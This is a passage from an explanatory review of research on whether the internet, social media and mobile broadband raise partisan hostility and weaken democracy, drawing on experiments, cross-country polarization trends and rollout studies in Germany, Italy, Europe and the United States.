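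The recent American decline has some of the same features. Nord and colleagues rate the 2024 election as free and fair and put the damage in the year after it. Their score for Congress's ability to check the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, as the Republican majority let the White House take over decisions about spending. Orbán took more than four years to bring about a comparable overall decline. The public's feelings are unlikely to have changed that much in twelve months.

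Voters still had a part in it. Americans returned to office a president who had tried to overturn his 2020 defeat, and Hungarians reelected Orbán in 2014, 2018 and 2022. Even if leaders do the damage, voters could vote them out, and hostility toward the other party might explain why they don't.

Graham and Svolik make this argument in *Democracy in America?* (2020). Almost everyone says yes when asked whether they support democracy, so the researchers instead made voters choose between democracy and other things they wanted. An early account, The Monkey Cage's *When Trump stretches democratic norms, do voters care?* (2018), describes how a representative sample of 1,692 American voters picked between pairs of invented candidates. The researchers assigned the candidates' parties, policies and backgrounds at random. They also gave some candidates an undemocratic position, such as closing polling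 stations in areas that favored the other party, or ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed.

On average, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7 percent of the vote. In pairings that resembled real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and held the policies typical of them, the loss was only about 3.5 percent. That would defeat a candidate in a tied race but not one who started with 55 percent. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views punished undemocratic candidates less, and everyone punished them less when the candidates' platforms were far apart.

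Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Montana's U.S. House seat, assaulted a reporter the day before the special election. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. They again concluded that few voters put democratic principles first.

The Polarization Research Lab points out weaknesses in both tests. Only 5 of Montana's 56 counties count mail and election-day ballots separately, and voters may have seen the assault as a crime or a loss of temper rather than an attack on democracy. The lab also objects that random assignment produces implausible candidates, who have one party's label and the other's policies. The 3.5 percent figure largely avoids this problem because it excludes those candidates, and excluding them makes the voters look worse.

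In a Yale press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that if so few voters in one of the oldest democracies punish undemocratic behavior, nobody should be surprised that voters in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela failed to stop aspiring autocrats.

Bartels and Svolik mostly address different questions, since Bartels asks who starts the damage to democracy and Svolik asks who might stop it. Neither shows that voters have become more willing to excuse undemocratic behavior by their own side. If Americans would have excused it just as readily in 1975, that willingness can't explain why democracy declined when it did. Graham and Svolik's experiment measured voters only once, so it can't show whether their willingness has changed.

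The kind of hostility may matter too. In an earlier American study, *Ethnic Antagonism Erodes Republicans' Commitment to Democracy*, Bartels found that resentment of the political claims of immigrants, Black Americans and Latinos predicted Republicans' undemocratic attitudes better than their feelings about the two parties did (Grossmann interviewed him about the study in *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding?*). A feeling thermometer for Democrats and Republicans doesn't measure that resentment directly.

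### Experiments that made partisans less hostile

Surveys often find that people who strongly dislike the other party are more willing to bend the rules against it. If the dislike causes this willingness, reducing the dislike should reduce the willingness too, and researchers can test this with a randomized trial.

*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not*, by the political scientists David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood, reports five experiments that shifted people's feelings about the other party. One method was a money game in which a supporter of that party treated the participant well or badly. The experiments changed people's feelings, but not their support for democratic norms or their willingness to hold their own party's politicians to account.

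*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), by Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and many colleagues, reports a much larger trial. About 32,000 Americans were randomly assigned to one of 25 short treatments, such as videos and quizzes, or to a comparison group. Nearly all the treatments made people less hostile to the other party, but only a handful reduced support for undemocratic practices. The treatments that reduced hostility most showed likable people with opposing views or stressed an identity that both sides share. Those that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected people's false beliefs about what the other side thinks or showed them what happens when a democracy collapses.

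So some treatments did make people more democratic, but making them like their opponents better did not reliably do so. Many people seem to tolerate cheating by their own side because they expect the other side to cheat. This suggests that social media could do harm that a feeling thermometer would not measure. A feed full of the other party's worst members could convince users that their opponents have already given up on democracy, whether or not it makes users like them any less.

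The trials are limited because a video lasts minutes, while partisan hostility can build up over decades, and a change of a few degrees might be too small to affect how anyone judges a crooked governor. They also measured survey answers, mostly in one country. Large and lasting hostility could still weaken a public's resistance to an autocrat, but the correlation that Falkenberg and colleagues cite can't establish this because the causation may be reversed.

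Many studies of social media measure only its effect on affective polarization, which is not enough to show an effect on democracy. If a study found that a platform made its users 2 degrees colder toward the other party, one would still need to know how many more votes a leader who packs the courts would win for each degree of coldness. Nobody has a good estimate of that number, and the experiments so far suggest that it is small.

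## Polarization trends across countries

Making partisans like each other better did little for their support for democracy, so hostility between parties is at best an indirect sign of democratic decline. But it has the longest record. Before 1985, when almost nobody had heard of the internet, pollsters in ten rich countries began asking voters how they felt about the parties. Boxell and colleagues collected these surveys to compare the American trend with others, and found that polarization fell in half of the countries they studied over the decades in which people went online.

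### How the twelve-country study works

The ten countries were all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 1973. The economists added Australia and New Zealand, whose usable surveys start in the early 1990s, because they thought the two would make interesting comparisons with the United States. Of the 149 surveys, 42 came from Germany and only 6 each from France, Japan and Switzerland.

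Some surveys asked how warmly people felt toward a party, and others asked how much they liked it or sympathized with it. The answers could run from 0 to 100, from 1 to 5 or from −5 to 5. The economists converted every scale to 0 to 100, so a German who answered +2 on the scale from −5 to 5 counts as 70. They left out people who named a party only when the interviewer pressed them, because interviewers did not press people in every survey.

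Each remaining respondent gets a score:

score = the sum, over all rival parties, of (that rival's supporters ÷ the supporters of all rivals) × (rating of own party − rating of that rival)

The country's affective polarization is the average of these scores, weighted so that the sample resembles the population. With only two parties, the fraction equals 1, so the score is the gap between the two ratings. In the invented country of Reds and Blues, the average Red had a gap of 45 and the average Blue 25, so with parties of equal size, affective polarization was 35.

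If the Reds' share of partisans rises to 60 percent, the index becomes 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25, or 37. It has risen by 2 points although nobody's feelings have changed, because the party with the more hostile supporters has grown. A trend in the index can therefore reflect changes in who supports which party as well as changes in feeling.

For each country, Boxell and colleagues fitted a straight line through the surveys and another line that could bend in 2000. The table gives the slopes they published in 2024, in points per decade.

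| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 | Surveys (after 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 | 17 (5) |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 | 6 (3) |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 | 6 (4) |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 | 12 (5) |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 | 11 (5) |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 | 10 (6) |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 | 6 (3) |
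| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 | 10 (7) |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 9 (5) |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 | 10 (5) |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 | 10 (3) |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 | 42 (18) |

Americans' ratings of the other party fell by 6.2 points a decade, more than the gap grew, so their ratings of their own party must have fallen slightly too. The gap rose unevenly, from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. In a January 2020 draft with data through the 2016 election, Boxell and colleagues estimated the 2016 gap at 45.9 points. Roughly a third of the increase since 1978 therefore seems to have come in the last four years.

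Over the whole period, only the rises in polarization in the United States and Denmark and the falls in Sweden and Germany are distinguishable from zero. The usual summary of the study, that polarization rose in six countries and fell in six, is therefore less certain than it sounds. The estimated rise in Switzerland is almost as large as the American one, but it is based on six surveys, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 2.4 points a decade to a rise of 12.6.

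### The argument from opposite trends

The 2020 draft expressed the case against the internet as a simple equation, in which polarization in any country equals a fixed starting level plus β times the percentage of people online. Each extra percentage point of internet use adds β degrees of polarization. If internet use in the United States rose from zero to 90 percent and explains the entire 28.9-degree rise in polarization, then β is 28.9 divided by 90, or about 0.32.

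The same β must also apply to Germany. If internet use there also rose by 90 points, German polarization should have grown by 29 points as well. Instead, it fell by 3.7 points a decade, or about 15 points over four decades. The internet can fully explain the American rise only if something else lowered German polarization by 44 points over the same years.

The algebra also implies that polarization should rise fastest where internet use rises fastest. Boxell and colleagues found that, if anything, internet use had grown faster in the countries where polarization fell. They added that polarization in the United States and Canada was already growing rapidly in the 1990s, too early for digital media to explain that growth.

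The model assumes that the internet has the same effect in every country, that this effect is linear, and that no other cause of polarization is correlated with internet use. According to the draft, these assumptions probably don't hold, but anyone who still blames the internet should name a specific, plausible way they fail. That is a reasonable request, and it has at least two answers.

One possible explanation is that digital media affects polarization differently in different countries. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues noted that research comparing several political systems found links between digital media and polarization that depended on the country. Hostile posts may polarize people more where two parties already divide voters by race and religion than where six parties take turns governing together. But Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Affective and interactional polarization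 align across countries*, found a similar pattern of hostility on Twitter in different countries. They analyzed every public post from 24 hours in September 2022 and picked out nine countries with enough political traffic. In all nine, including Germany and the United States, posts that mentioned someone on the other side were more toxic than posts that mentioned an ally. One day of posts can't reveal a trend, but the result makes it harder to argue that Germany avoided growing polarization because its Twitter was politer.

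The other answer is that something else reduced polarization in the countries where it fell, and the study suggests a possible cause.

### Which factors moved with polarization

Boxell and colleagues ranked countries by how fast polarization had changed and by how fast each possible cause had changed, then checked how well the rankings agreed. Voters tended to grow more hostile in countries where the political parties moved apart on policy (elite polarization), and this association was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011). The nonwhite share of the population had the next strongest association, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The number of private 24-hour news channels and the sorting of voters into ideologically uniform parties also moved with polarization, but so weakly that the pattern could be due to chance. Inequality, trade, the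 foreign-born share and the share of people getting news online had little relation to polarization or a negative one.

These rankings suggest the kind of offset that the draft called for. According to the expert ratings of party positions cited there, parties moved closer together in Australia, Britain, Germany, Norway and Sweden, the five countries in that version where polarization fell. If this convergence reduced polarization by more than the internet raised it, polarization would have fallen overall. The same evidence also strengthens the rival explanation for the United States, where the parties moved apart faster than in any other country in the draft.

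But twelve countries are too few to separate these causes. The published article tested eight factors. If the tests were independent and none of the factors were related to polarization, the chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance is about one in three. The United States is near one end of several rankings, so its experience fits many theories. The economists also acknowledge that elite polarization may partly result from voters' hostility. Even whether elite polarization has risen or fallen is uncertain, since a review by Falkenberg and colleagues cites data from 21 rich countries in which political elites moved slightly further apart.

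Boxell and colleagues became more reserved about what their comparison showed about the internet as they added countries. In the abstract of the 2020 draft, they called the findings "less consistent" with explanations such as the internet and rising inequality. By the August 2021 revision, the abstract said only that they had related trends in polarization to trends in possible causes, and the published abstract is equally neutral. Their reading of the data stayed the same, as the published conclusion still lists internet penetration among the factors that show no positive association.

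### After 2000

The slopes in the table's two right-hand columns are the best reason for caution. After 2000, polarization rose in every country except Britain and Germany. In eleven of the twelve countries, all but Switzerland, the trend was more upward after 2000 than before, as a rise sped up, a fall slowed or a fall turned into a rise. A common cause that arrived around 2000 in countries already heading in different directions would produce this pattern. The simple model misses it because it allows countries to have different starting levels but not different trends.

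On this reading, the internet could explain a little under half of the American rise after 2000, which was 9.3 points a decade. This estimate assumes that the internet caused the entire increase in slope seen in a mid-ranked country, about 4 points a decade, and that each country's earlier trend would otherwise have continued. Using the American increase in slope of 6.5 points instead gives a share of 70 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because they attribute to the internet everything new that raised hostility after 2000, including wars and a financial crisis.

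The estimates for individual countries are also imprecise. Taken one by one, only the American rise and the German fall after 2000 are distinguishable from zero. Boxell and colleagues found almost no correlation between how fast internet use grew in a country after 2000 and how fast the country polarized in those years (rank correlation −0.08). That test is weak, though, because internet use grew at similar speeds in these countries.

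Small changes in method can reverse a country's trend. Counting only each country's two largest parties turns Canada's rise into a fall and Japan's slight fall into a rise of 23 points a decade. The Japanese figure comes from three surveys, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 10 to a rise of 56. The Canadian two-party figure was a rise of 14.5 points a decade in the 2020 draft, which had four usable surveys, and is a fall of 3.3 in the published version, which has five. Rounding every answer to a five-point scale makes Switzerland's rise larger than that of the United States. The American rise and the long German and Swedish falls hold under all of these variations.

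### Newer series

The fall in German polarization nearly disappears in a different set of surveys. Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and Maye (2023), in *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective*, assembled 191 election studies from 18 democracies between 1961 and 2020. Boxell and colleagues had used frequent German opinion polls and kept only West Germans throughout. Garzia's team used the national election studies, included East Germans from 1990, and found a fall of less than half a point a decade. Britain's trend also changed, from falling to rising, once they added three early elections with very low polarization.

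Among people who identify with a party, Garzia's team found polarization rising in eleven countries and falling in six. They then used a measure that covers all voters by treating each person's best-liked party as their own. On that measure, polarization clearly rose only in the United States and Germany and fell markedly in Sweden. No other country had a trend distinguishable from zero.

So polarization in Germany, the main counterexample in the argument from opposite trends, can fall, stay flat or rise depending on who is counted. Garzia's team suspect that in some countries moderates stopped identifying with any party and left a more radical core, which would raise polarization among partisans without changing the whole public much. Their overall conclusion still favors the skeptics, because they found only two clear rises in the whole electorate, and a technology that greatly raised hostility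 everywhere should have produced more.

*How warm are political interactions* reached a similar result using surveys from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters in many countries the same questions. The estimated gap between people's ratings of their own party and of other parties grew slightly between 1996 and 2019, though the true change could be zero. Over the same period, votes spread across more parties, and the chance that two randomly chosen citizens supported different parties rose from 70.8 to 75.1 percent. People therefore became more likely to meet supporters of other parties, but did not dislike them much more.

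These studies all measure the gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate others, which stays the same if both ratings fall equally. A voter might rate her own party at 80 and the others at 45, then ten years later rate them at 70 and 35. Her gap is 35 both times, but she has gone from strongly liking her own party and barely disliking the others to feeling about as much dislike as affection. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, looked for this kind of change in 143 elections from 1961 to 2022. Ratings of other parties fell in nine of the twelve countries, and ratings of people's own party fell in eleven. Dislike grew relative to affection in ten countries, and the shift was statistically significant in six, including Germany, Britain and Spain.

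This decline in ratings is the closest thing in the survey record to a change shared by most rich democracies. Someone could reasonably blame the internet for it, because a feed that makes every politician look corrupt would lower all the ratings without changing the gap between them. But the figures come from straight lines fitted through six decades of data, so they don't show whether the decline began with the internet or with the disillusionments of the 1970s.

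*Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff 2025) covers far more of the world, drawing on about 3.5 million survey responses from 35 survey programs. Its dataset, PolarCAP, covers 92 countries and 49 years, though it estimates affective polarization for fewer of them. It counts a society as polarized when its camps are far apart and each is internally united, and a statistical model fills in the years between surveys. In this series, the steep rise in American hostility begins in the second half of the 1990s, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker of the House. Mehlhaff links it to Gingrich's attacks on Democrats and the close contest for control of Congress. Spanish polarization dipped around 2000 and climbed rapidly after the Iraq war and the Madrid train bombings of 2004. These links are suggestive at best, because most countries have some crisis that could be matched with any peak.

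Mehlhaff also compared five existing sets of polarization estimates, including Boxell's and two from Garzia's team, over the countries and years they share. Eight of the ten pairwise correlations were below 0.7 and five were below 0.5, although the datasets use similar surveys and formulas. PolarCAP's correlations with the others are between 0.10 and 0.26, partly because it deliberately defines polarization differently. A researcher testing whether the internet raised polarization may therefore get a different answer depending on which dataset she uses.

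### What longer series would settle

More years of consistent data could show when the trend changed. The American series in the twelve-country study has only five surveys after 2000, too few to tell whether the trend changed in 2004 or 2010. Haidt's account requires a change after 2009, but Mehlhaff's series shows hostility rising a decade earlier. Yearly surveys with unchanged wording in a few dozen countries could show whether hostility turned upward soon after smartphones spread in each country, or at elections and when new parties broke through.

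Newer data could also show what happens when social media use declines. PolarCAP stops in 2019 and the twelve-country study in 2020, just as Americans began using social media less. If hostility fell along with use, that would support the case against the platforms. If it stayed high, the result would be harder to interpret, because hostility caused by the platforms might persist after use falls.

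Better time series would help less with the question of cause. Rich countries got the internet within a few years of one another and shared a financial crisis soon afterward, so a simultaneous change in their polarization trends would fit both explanations. Data from more countries would help, because poorer countries went online later. Falkenberg and colleagues report estimates of the level of affective polarization in 53 countries, with Turkey, Hungary and Kenya among the highest, but many other countries have no estimates. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 155 countries but concerns political attitudes, and people can disagree about policy without disliking each other.

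### Older Americans and the internet

Comparing people within one country avoids many of these problems, because everyone has the same parties and answers the same survey. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, compared Americans by how likely they were to be online. In 2012, fewer than 20 percent of Americans aged 65 and over used social media, against 80 percent of those aged 18 to 29. If social media were the main cause of polarization, the young should have polarized more than the old.

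The economists combined eight measures of polarization, from feelings about the parties to straight-ticket voting (choosing the same party for every office). The data came from the American National Election Study and covered 1996 to 2016 (Brown University, 2017). Polarization grew more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, on the combined index and on all but one of the separate measures. A working paper by Boxell and colleagues had found the same pattern when comparing people over 75 with the same younger group, so the result doesn't depend on which of these cutoffs is used for old age. They estimated that the internet explained a small share of the recent growth in polarization.

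The people online in 1996 differed from those online in 2016, so a change among "internet users" may only reflect who joined. In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, the same economists avoided this problem by using a fixed formula to predict internet use from people's characteristics. Compared with earlier Republican candidates, Donald Trump did, if anything, unusually well among the groups least active online.

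An obvious objection is that the internet can affect people who never use it. A retired man without a Facebook account may hear about a viral outrage from his daughter, see it on cable news, or vote for a candidate who learned to campaign on Twitter. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the three economists agreed that such effects would increase the internet's possible role. But they wrote that the internet could be the main driver only if the indirect effects and the differences between people were large relative to the direct effect.

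Suppose, as an invented example, that polarization rose by 10 points among the young, 80 percent of whom use social media, and by 14 among the old, 20 percent of whom do. If social media were the only cause and its indirect effects reached everyone equally, those effects would cancel out of the comparison. The extra 60 percentage points of use among the young would then go with 4 points less polarization, so using the platforms would have to make people less polarized. If social media is still the only cause, the alternative is that older people are more easily polarized, either by their own time online or by what reaches them secondhand. That may be true of retired people who watch a great deal of partisan television, but the age comparison can't show it.

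## What happened where broadband and mobile internet arrived

Rollout studies compare towns that got fast internet early with similar towns that got it late. They pick up some of the secondhand effects that a comparison of young and old Americans misses, because election results include the votes of people who have never been online. Early studies of home broadband before about 2008 mostly found that people voted less or took less part in public life. Later studies of mobile internet found that governments lost support and that populists gained in Europe.

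### Home broadband before social media

The West German telephone monopoly fixed the routes of most of its cables in the 1960s. A copper wire ran from each home to a local exchange, and its length did not affect phone calls. DSL later carried broadband over the same wires, but its signal fades with distance and becomes too weak at about 4,200 meters. Whether a village could get broadband in 2005 therefore depended partly on where engineers had found a building for an exchange forty years earlier.

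*E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) used this accident as an instrumental variable. It measured how election results changed between 1995–1999 and 2004–2008 in 3,333 small West German municipalities, comparing only those served by the same exchange. Beyond the 4,200-meter limit, the share of homes that could get DSL was 14 percentage points lower, and turnout fell about half a point less. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate that going from no broadband to full coverage cut turnout by 3.6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 5.5. Turnout in the two groups had moved in parallel during the 1990s, before DSL arrived. The economists think online entertainment explains the effect. People with broadband watched less television, which had been the main source of national political news in Germany.

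No type of party gained consistently. The estimated effect on the far-right fringe was a fall of 0.3 points, and the data rule out a gain of more than about a quarter of a point. That null result is informative, at least for small places in the years before German parties campaigned on social media. The result for East Germany is much less informative. There the economists compared areas where the phone company had installed a type of fiber that turned out not to work with DSL with other areas. They found no effect on turnout, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so they could have missed an effect twice as large as the one in the west.

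Britain's telephone network dates from the 1930s, and there too a household's distance from the exchange affected its broadband connection. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2018) followed a panel of British households from 1997 to 2009. Once broadband arrived, several measures of civic engagement and of time spent with other people fell more among those who lived closer to an exchange. Before broadband, distance from the exchange had made no difference. This gives some support to Haidt's argument that social media weakened the networks of trust that hold a democracy together, but the decline came before the changes of 2009 to 2012 that he blames. The result may also be local, since the paper cites an earlier study of East Germany that found no such effect.

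*The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) measured hostility between the American parties directly, using large election surveys from 2004 and 2008. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996, states passed different rules on how much cities could charge companies for laying cable under streets and parks. Looser rules made broadband cheaper to build. The researchers combined the surveys with an index of these rules and estimated that partisan hostility would have been about 2 points higher if every state had adopted the loosest rules. The effect was similar among people with little interest in politics. The researchers think the likely cause is partisan news, which broadband users saw far more of than people with dial-up connections.

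The surveys had many respondents, but the rules varied only between states, so the link from rules to broadband is based on 48 cases. Lelkes and colleagues checked that the rules were unrelated to a state's income, its ideology, its governor's party and its residents' feelings about the parties in 2000. But with so few states, such checks can miss a real difference. The researchers partly addressed this by using each county's terrain in place of the rules, since cables cost more to lay on steep ground, and got much the same result. The Polarization Research Lab points out that they could also have considered comparing hostility before and after broadband arrived, though the surveys may not go back far enough.

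### Italy, before and after the Five Star Movement

In Italy, too, the cost of supplying broadband to a town depended on its place in the old telephone network. Campante, Durante and Sobbrio used this in *Politics 2.0* to study broadband's effects on Italian towns over a longer period than Falck and colleagues had covered in Germany. Until 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections, as it had in West Germany. But it was also associated with more political activity of other kinds, including local protest groups that organized online.

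Those groups came together in the Five Star Movement, led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, whose blog was already popular. *Politics 2.0*, the economists' own summary on VoxEU, reports that from 2008 the movement was more likely to appear on local ballots, and did better, where people had broadband. In 2013 it won about a quarter of the vote in its first national election. By then broadband's negative effect on turnout had essentially disappeared.

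Broadband had different effects on the same towns five years apart. An economist whose data ended in 2008 would have concluded that the internet made Italians apathetic. The likeliest explanation is that broadband drew some people away from ordinary politics, and a politician then worked out how to reach them online. Falck and colleagues' data also ended in 2008, five years before the Alternative for Germany (AfD) was founded, so their finding that fringe parties did not gain may not have held for long.

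The Five Star Movement grew out of a blog, so it is a poor guide to populist parties in general, but there is also some evidence on the AfD. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) reports that Schaub and Morisi confirmed the Italian result using surveys about the Five Star Movement in 2013 and the AfD in 2017. Surveys taken at one moment can't show whether well-connected places were already turning toward such parties, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison over time.

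### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Guriev and his co-authors were the first to study how 3G affected politics throughout the world. 3G networks were the first mobile networks fast enough for people to browse the web and watch videos on a phone. The economists used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. The surveys asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether they thought government corruption was widespread. The economists matched the answers to maps of 3G coverage and compared how answers changed in regions that got 3G sooner and regions that got it later.

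Over the decade, 3G coverage reached an extra 39 percent of people in the average region. The economists estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share of people who saw widespread corruption by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. On an index that combines the four questions, the effect was about as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment. The effect was larger in rural areas and among people with less education, and there was none among people with university degrees.

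Phone companies don't choose where to build at random, so Guriev and colleagues checked for other explanations. Confidence was not already falling in regions that were about to get 3G. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but barely any internet, did not reduce confidence, and if anything raised it. 3G had no effect on how satisfied people were with their lives or on their trust in the local police, whom they can judge from direct experience. When the economists compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effect was smaller but mostly remained.

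They also studied 452 regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year. Confidence was flat before the jump and fell right after it. But they calculated that this test would reliably detect an earlier decline only if it was steeper than about 1.9 points a year, roughly half of the estimated effect. If a slower decline had begun before 3G arrived, the test could have missed it, and that decline would account for part of the result.

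The last check used lightning strikes, which damage phone masts. Companies built 3G networks more slowly where storms are frequent, especially in poorer countries that can't afford much protective equipment. In those countries, the lightning-based estimate of the effect was more than twice as large as the one from the simple comparison. That estimate implies a persuasion rate (the share of people reached who change their minds) of 115 percent, which is impossible unless the effect also reaches people other than the phones' owners.

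People who don't use the internet can still hear about what is posted there. In March 2017 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny posted a film on YouTube about the wealth of the prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, and state television ignored it. Two weeks later, a national survey found that 9.6 percent of Russians who had never used the internet had seen the film or heard about it. But the lightning estimate may also be too high, if stormy regions differ from calm ones in ways that the economists' controls for terrain and population density didn't remove.

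### Where the effect vanished or reversed

The effect depended on what people could read online. Where governments censored the internet, 3G got people connected but had no effect on confidence. Where the internet was free, confidence fell, and it fell most in countries where the government controlled newspapers and television, as one would expect if people were learning things their rulers had kept from them. Confidence may also have fallen in the censored countries without people admitting it. Interviewers collected most of the answers face to face, and people living under censorship may not have wanted to tell a stranger.

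Guriev and colleagues also ranked 104 countries by corruption, measured by how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit's country reports gave to the subject. In the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain), 3G raised approval of the government. The researchers suggest that people who read about scandals elsewhere came to think better of their own officials.

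Mobile internet did not lower trust in honest governments as much as in corrupt ones, which supports the claim that the internet's effects depend on the setting. When the economists randomly shuffled the corruption ranking 500 times, they almost never got a result this strong for the least corrupt group. However, the least corrupt countries are also rich and have long-established newspapers and broadcasters, so it is hard to know whether honesty made the difference. The result holds if the group includes the next five countries in the ranking, but disappears if it also includes the United States, which ranks fourteenth.

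The economists then tested whether people with 3G knew more about actual corruption. When reports of corruption in a country rose by one standard deviation, belief that the government was clean fell by 2.9 points in regions with full 3G coverage and by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points in regions with none. They ran a similar test with the Panama Papers, the documents about offshore companies that journalists published in April 2016. In countries with many such companies, the gap in perceived corruption between regions with and without 3G was wider. The gap existed before the leak and grew afterwards, but the growth is statistically significant only if the poorest countries are excluded. At least some of the lost confidence therefore came from people learning about real corruption.

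### Populists in European elections

Lost confidence matters for democratic decline mainly if it changes who governs. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European countries between 2007 and 2018. Over the decade, 3G coverage in the average district rose from 37 to 90 percent of the population. The table shows their estimates of how this expansion affected the vote.

| | Average share of the vote | Estimated effect of a decade of 3G |
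|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's party | 30% | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populist parties | 13.6% | +4.6 points |
| Left-wing populist parties | 6.5% | +3.6 points |
| All populist parties | 26% | +6.1 points |

The last row is smaller than the sum of the two above it because it also includes populists who fit neither label, and they did not gain. Other opposition parties did not gain either, and the estimate for the Greens is close to zero, with a small margin of error. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*, a summary for general readers, suggests that a populist message is simple enough for a short post, while the Greens have to persuade voters to accept costs to protect the planet.

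Turnout fell by 2 points, and part of the populist gain came from other people not voting. As a share of all registered voters, populists gained 2.5 points, which is a real shift but less than half the headline figure.

The evidence from elections is weaker than the evidence on confidence. Lightning doesn't slow the building of networks in Europe, so the economists could not use it there. They adjusted for events that affected all of Europe in a given year, and for national unemployment and income, but a shock that hit one country harder than others could still look like an effect of 3G. It is also unclear how 3G apparently reduced ruling parties' vote share by almost 5 points, because across Europe as a whole it had practically no effect on approval of governments, though it did have one in the countryside. Perhaps voters thought no worse of their governments but found someone they liked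 better.

Manacorda, Tabellini and Tesei (2022), in *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics*, worked on a much finer scale, with results from 82,094 municipalities in twenty European countries between 2007 and 2017. They looked at what they call communitarian parties, which favor the nation and the native-born over immigrants, minorities and the European Union, and did not sort parties by populism.

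Their instrumental variable draws on research showing that managers tend to steer investment toward the places they come from, especially when business is good and shareholders aren't paying attention. The economists found that municipalities near the birthplace of a telecom manager got better mobile coverage, particularly when the national network was growing fast. Over the decade, coverage rose from 68 to 97 percent of the population. They estimate that this added between 2 and 3.4 points to the vote for right-wing communitarian parties, a third to a half of those parties' growth. The effect was larger in places with high unemployment, slow income growth or little education.

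The main doubt is that managers tend to be born in larger and richer towns than average, and the areas around those towns might have been changing politically for other reasons. The economists ran many checks on this. Their estimate also agrees with the other study's estimate for the right-wing vote, even though the two teams used different party lists, districts and methods. For every 10 points of extra coverage, Guriev and colleagues found a gain of about 0.9 points for right-wing populists, and Manacorda and colleagues found 0.7 to 1.2 points for communitarian parties.

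The studies differ on left-wing populism and turnout. Manacorda and colleagues found no sign that mobile internet helped left-wing populists or changed how many people voted. The most successful left-wing populists of those years were in southern European countries that the debt crisis hit hard, so the gain that Guriev and colleagues found on the left may partly reflect the crisis. If so, their finding on the left is less reliable than the finding of a gain on the right.

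Manacorda and colleagues also used surveys to test whether the internet changed opinions or, as Williams argues, merely exposed them. People who got mobile internet became more opposed to immigration, more nationalistic and less tolerant of minorities, mostly because those who already leaned that way became more extreme. This partly supports Williams's view, since the internet converted few liberals. But it did more than expose existing opinions, because people who already wanted less immigration became more strongly opposed to it.

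### The United States

Nikita Melnikov, who co-wrote the 3G study, made a similar comparison for the United States, covering 1,765,114 people in 31,499 ZIP codes between 2008 and 2017. According to a seminar summary from the Toulouse School of Economics (2024), Democrats who got 3G became more liberal and more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, while Republicans moved the other way. Melnikov links the change partly to false news among Republicans and partly to ordinary news among Democrats.

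This seems to conflict with Boxell and colleagues' finding that polarization grew most among older Americans, who used the internet least. Both can be right if older people react more strongly to what does reach them. The worldwide 3G study fits that idea, since people under 25 lost less confidence in their governments than anyone else. But in Europe, the communitarian parties gained less in municipalities with an ageing population, which doesn't fit it. Alternatively, 3G may have led moderates to stop identifying with either party without changing anyone's mind. Garzia's team suspect a similar shift in some countries.

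Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020 but had little effect on races for Congress or earlier presidential elections. Their evidence comes from counties that happened to have more early users because of South by Southwest, the festival in Austin, Texas, where Twitter first became popular in March 2007. Those counties still had more Twitter users years later. The researchers suggest that Twitter's users, who were mostly liberal, turned some moderates against Donald Trump.

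Haidt may still be right that Trump mastered the new medium. Television and newspapers repeated Trump's tweets everywhere, including in counties where hardly anyone had a Twitter account. If that coverage helped him, it helped him in both groups of counties, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. The study shows that Twitter use reduced his vote, but not whether he would have done better or worse if Twitter had not existed.

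### Governments that had rarely lost

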